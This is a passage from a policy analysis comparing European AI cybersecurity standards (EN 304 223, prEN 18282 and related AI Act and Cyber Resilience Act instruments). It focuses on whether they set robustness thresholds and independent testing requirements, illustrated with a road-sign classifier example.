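EN 304 223 refers readers to two companion documents. The first, TR 104 128, is a guide to implementing the provisions. It grew out of a guide that DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. According to NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the British guide links detailed actions to examples of AI in use. Such examples can show an assessor what a reasonable threat model or test plan looks like, but TR 104 128 is a technical report and cannot add requirements to the standard.

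The second, TS 104 216, covers assessing whether systems conform to the provisions. In January 2026 techUK described it as still in development. Its legal weight is limited because ETSI lists both companion documents among the references that conformance does not require. Even if TS 104 216 contained a minimum robustness score, an organisation could conform to EN 304 223 without reaching it, though a customer or certification body could still insist on it.

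ETSI's TS 104 008, from January 2026, covers continuous auditing, which means checking a system while it is in use. This suits AI systems because they can change with each update or as their data change. In the road-sign example, regular checks could catch an update that lowered the 60% result, but they would not uncover the 20% result if they all used the same standard attack.

### Practices or results?

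The main argument for a baseline of practices is that attackers can compromise an AI system in many ways. A robust accuracy score does not show whether a criminal could replace the classifier with a sabotaged copy on its way to the carmaker. EN 304 223 addresses this by requiring developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Altering a file changes its code, so the carmaker can recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. Other provisions cover access to training data, permissions on connected systems and plans for recovering from an attack. DSIT similarly explained the draft's wide scope by noting that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model.

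The same practices also suit very different systems, but a single threshold would not. A spam filter and a chatbot both need access controls and an incident plan. DSIT wanted a flexible code that could adapt as the field developed.

ETSI's 2021 survey suggests that required practices also go out of date more slowly than a threshold tied to one attack. Neither ETSI nor DSIT gave this as the reason for leaving thresholds out, and EN 304 223 does not explain the omission.

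The objection is that an organisation can complete the paperwork while its system remains easy to attack, as the first road-sign manufacturer did. This objection is strongest for testing, where the organisation chooses the attack, can employ its own testers and decides whether the result is good enough. A buyer who sees only a statement of conformity cannot tell the two manufacturers apart.

The UK government takes a stricter view of testing for the most powerful models. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). More than 100 specialists at the government's AI Security Institute test the most powerful models independently. The statement mentions neither the Code nor EN 304 223, and a company that makes road-sign classifiers could not expect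 the institute to test them. But that company also has an interest in a good result, so the reason for independent testing applies to it too.

ETSI could close part of this gap without setting a pass mark. It could require independent testing for systems that are likely to be attacked, and require the testers to try at least one attack designed for the defence in use. The developer would have to give the operator the results, the attack, its limits and the computing budget. Both road-sign manufacturers would probably discover that their classifier was weak, and the carmaker could decide what to do about it. These requirements would cost more to meet, and the result would still depend on the tester's skill. They would also revive the dispute over prescriptive testing that led DSIT to remove red teaming from the draft.

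## 2025 to 2026: the separate CEN-CENELEC standard for the AI Act

EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) dates from before the Act became law, and the two organisations accepted the final request, M/593, in May 2023. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the request calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures. Where a standard cannot cover every use of AI, it should at least offer providers a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of 30 April 2025. Their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for public enquiry in May 2026.

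### ETSI's map of the AI Act

In May 2025, a month after publishing the baseline as TS 104 223, ETSI compared its work with the AI Act in a technical report, TR 104 065. ETSI had not started any work in response to the Commission's request, but in the report it matched the baseline's 13 principles to articles of the Act.

| Principle | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 4 (AI literacy) |
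| 2. Secure design | 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) |
| 3. Threats and risks | 9 (risk management) |
| 4. Human responsibility | 14 (human oversight) |
| 5. Assets | 9, 10 (data governance) |
| 6. Infrastructure | 9, 10, 15 |
| 7. Supply chain | 10, 15 |
| 8. Documentation | 9, 10, 14, 15 |
| 9. Testing | 9, 10, 15 |
| 10. Communication with users | 14, 50 (transparency), 72 (monitoring after sale), others |
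| 11. Updates | 72 |
| 12. Monitoring | 9, 10, 14, 15, 72 |
| 13. Disposal | 9, 10, 15 |

Seven of the 13 principles map to Article 15, and ETSI considered principle 2 much more detailed than the Act about what developers and operators must do. The mapping is rough. It does not link the documentation principle to Article 11, which requires technical documentation. When ETSI mapped its other documents in the same report, it warned that a match does not fully guarantee that an article's intent is met. A provider can offer its EN 304 223 records as evidence, but it has to show that they are enough.

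ETSI had little to report on measurement. It called metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "a topic gaining interest" and pointed to a first requirement in its specification on explaining AI decisions. Its 2024 testing report had gone further, suggesting that testers set a robustness goal in advance.

ETSI's texts can have only a minor role in prEN 18282 as drafted. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), has no normative references (outside documents that a user must follow to conform). JTC 21, the joint committee that wrote the draft, could mention EN 304 223 as background, but a provider could ignore it and still conform.

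### How prEN 18282 works

The draft sets out a sequence of steps for a provider, from describing the system to documenting the tests. JTC 21 wrote it for high-risk systems, but other providers may use it voluntarily, including the maker of the road-sign classifier. The right-hand column below is an illustration and does not come from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | For the road-sign classifier |
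|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances: context, assets and conditions of use | Cars on public roads; the model and its training photographs |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities specific to AI | Small changes to an image can alter the label |
| 8 | Threats | Someone puts stickers on stop signs |
| 9 | Risks, including which ones to accept | A car fails to stop |
| 10 | Measures | Adversarial training; a check against a map |
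| 11 | Verification and testing | Attacks on the classifier before release |
| 12 | Documentation | Test reports and instructions for the carmaker |

Clause 10 closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). For each of the five kinds of attack listed there, it has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. The draft defines "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempt, and "control" as limiting or managing the consequences over time. The manufacturer might use adversarial training to prevent evasion and screen for suspicious images to detect it. The carmaker might control the consequences by slowing the car whenever the camera's reading doesn't match the map. A further subclause covers threats to generative AI.

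The output filter from the 2026 experiment with planted secrets would fit under prevention or control.

The draft's introduction allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The draft also disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. Both points are sensible when so few defences last. But the provider is the first to decide what is attainable, so the strictness of the requirements depends largely on how hard an assessor questions the justification.

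### Acceptance criteria

Clause 11 is more specific about testing than EN 304 223. It has separate subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red teaming, which DSIT had removed from the British Code. The subclause on adversarial attacks covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Another subclause covers which events in a system's life trigger testing and, depending on its wording, could close the gap in EN 304 223 on retesting after updates.

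A robustness threshold would belong in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". The free sample of the draft shows only the clause's heading, which leaves unclear whether the clause sets any numbers. The full text is for sale, and the German edition is listed from €149.80 in *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) by DIN, Germany's standards body.

The contents list shows clauses 11.9 and 12 both beginning on page 39, so the acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 take up less than a page, for every kind of attack and every kind of high-risk system. That is enough room for a rule about how providers should set their thresholds, or perhaps for one general figure, but hardly for a separate figure for each attack and use. The clause most likely leaves the numbers to the provider, as Article 9 of the Act already does.

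According to the scope statement, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. These criteria could be objective without JTC 21 setting any numbers, because an assessor can check whether a provider fixed its threshold before the test and then met it, even if the provider chose the threshold.

For the road-sign classifier, a figure in the standard might matter less than the assumption about the attacker. The classifier gets 60% right under the standard attack and 20% under the adaptive one:

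| Who sets the minimum | Minimum | Attacker assumed to know the defence? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 50% | No | 60% | passes |
| Manufacturer | 50% | Yes | 20% | fails |
| Manufacturer | 15% | Yes | 20% | passes, if it can justify 15% |
| Standard | 50% | No | 60% | passes |
| Standard | 50% | Yes | 20% | fails |

A common minimum of 50%, whoever sets it, would stop the manufacturer from choosing 15%, but the manufacturer could still assume an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier. If clause 11.5.4 requires providers to state and defend that assumption, an assessor can at least challenge it. The challenge would be easy in this case, since anyone can buy one of the cars and study its classifier.

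### The two standards compared

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AI systems that organisations deploy, whatever their risk | High-risk systems; others voluntarily |
| Subject | AI security, including infrastructure, supply chain and staff training | Security problems specific to AI |
| Main addressees | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service |
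| Tests for particular attacks | No required list | Separate subclauses for several kinds of attack |
| Acceptance criteria | None | One short clause |
| Access | Free | Paid |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption for the requirements it covers, if the Commission cites it |

The two texts overlap less than their titles suggest. ETSI's text covers AI systems broadly but excludes those that academics build only for research. DIN describes prEN 18282 as addressing AI systems specifically, not conventional cybersecurity. The draft relies on other standards to protect the servers and networks. Its recommended organisational controls, such as an information security management system, are in a non-binding annex.

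A company that followed only prEN 18282 could therefore test its model carefully but run it on a badly protected server. If it followed only EN 304 223, it might protect the server well without anyone seriously attacking the model to test it. It makes sense for providers of high-risk systems to use both, because EN 304 223 covers much of what the CEN-CENELEC draft leaves out.

### The companion standard on robustness

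JTC 21 planned a separate standard for accuracy and robustness, the subjects of the first four paragraphs of Article 15. The standard was originally part 2 of a framework on trustworthy AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 survey of the rules for AI agents, summarised the standard's content as performance metrics, testing frameworks and adversarial resilience. A project entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, suggests a more general standard, with "high-level horizontal requirements" (requirements for all sectors) and a method for adapting them to particular domains. Neither description mentions minimum scores.

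The comment period on that draft closed in January 2026, and JTC 21 has since divided the material into separate parts. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standards work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as part 4 and robustness as a new part 5, and gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for both. The committee may be able to reuse its earlier text, but the robustness standard is probably further from completion than prEN 18282.

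International work may help. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) is a draft statistical method for assessing robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* explains that an earlier part of the series treats statistical robustness as a limited drop in performance compared with results on unaltered data. A shared method would let laboratories report comparable figures, but someone would still have to decide how large a drop is acceptable.

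### Can a standard set the number yet?

Doubts about this predate the Act. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that even the best methods for securing AI models had limits, and that some models would be fit for high-risk uses only if other parts of the system made up for their weaknesses. In the same year, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, the report recommended more research in areas where the technology was holding back standardisation. ENISA also wanted guidance on applying existing software security standards to AI, which is close to what ETSI and DSIT later produced.

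More recent authors want measurable criteria, but not one number for all high-risk systems. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two published studies of medical image classifiers to show why. One tested a classifier for kidney cancer against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the classifier told diseased from healthy cases before and after the change, but a ten-point drop would mean something quite different in each. The paper argues that general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. It proposes standards for each domain, linked to a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks, with clear requirements for choosing metrics and thresholds.

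Bisconti and Galisai also want sector profiles to supply the thresholds. StandICT.eu lists Bisconti among the experts involved in JTC 21's trustworthiness framework, so this is partly a view from inside the process. In the meantime, they suggest, a general standard could require several things that do not depend on an agreed number:

- adversarial testing by a team independent of the developers;
- confidence intervals for metrics that matter to safety;
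- test environments that outsiders can use to repeat the results;
- where no threshold is known, gradual release with monitoring for early signs of harm.

The first and third of these would help most with the road-sign classifier, because they make it more likely that someone other than the manufacturer chooses an attack.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automated compliance checks on generative AI, lets the provider declare a threshold but puts a floor under it:

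threshold = max( floor, claimed robustness − tolerated drop )

Suppose the road-sign manufacturer claims 60%, tolerates a drop of 10 points and faces a floor of 45%. Its threshold is then 50%. If it had claimed only 40%, the threshold would be 30% without the floor and 45% with it. The floor therefore limits how much easier a manufacturer can make the test by claiming less. It would come from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

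This is a practical answer to the Act's vague wording, and it leaves a record that an assessor can check. But it doesn't say which attack to use, so the manufacturer could still choose the standard one. A floor is most useful where standard tests already give fairly similar results, as they do for well-studied image classifiers, but it would give false comfort for language models.

### The position in December 2026

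The German enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. To save time, the two organisations now allow a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. They do not appear to have announced the result for prEN 18282 by early December, and there is no sign that the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. For now, prEN 18282 gives no presumption of conformity either.

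On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited another of JTC 21's standards, EN 18286 on quality management (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). That standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider can already get a presumption of conformity for its management processes but not for its system's resistance to attack.

Outsiders have trouble following any of this. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, pressed the Commission for more openness in the writing of harmonised AI standards. For example, members of the public have to buy the draft to read clause 11.9, which may largely determine what counts as secure enough under EU law.

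The July 2026 amendment to the Act, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of high-risk systems more time. Most of their duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. If JTC 21 keeps to its plan, providers of systems for the sensitive uses will have almost eleven months between the publication of prEN 18282 and the start of their duties, less the time the Commission takes to cite the standard.

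Some providers can use the Cyber Resilience Act instead. Under Article 12 of that Act, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that Act requires, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Neither Act specifies that level, so the original difficulty remains.

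One essential requirement is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a successful adaptive attack counts as one, a biometric system with the road-sign classifier's results would have difficulty meeting this requirement once its maker discovered the 20% figure. As under EN 304 223, a maker that avoided difficult tests would have fewer known vulnerabilities to fix, although an authority could fault the risk assessment that the Act requires for missing such an obvious attack.

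Standards for this route are also still being issued. In *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that ETSI had put 17 of them up for approval. ETSI may therefore still influence how some AI providers meet Article 15. The European Commission dates the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act to 18 November in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.
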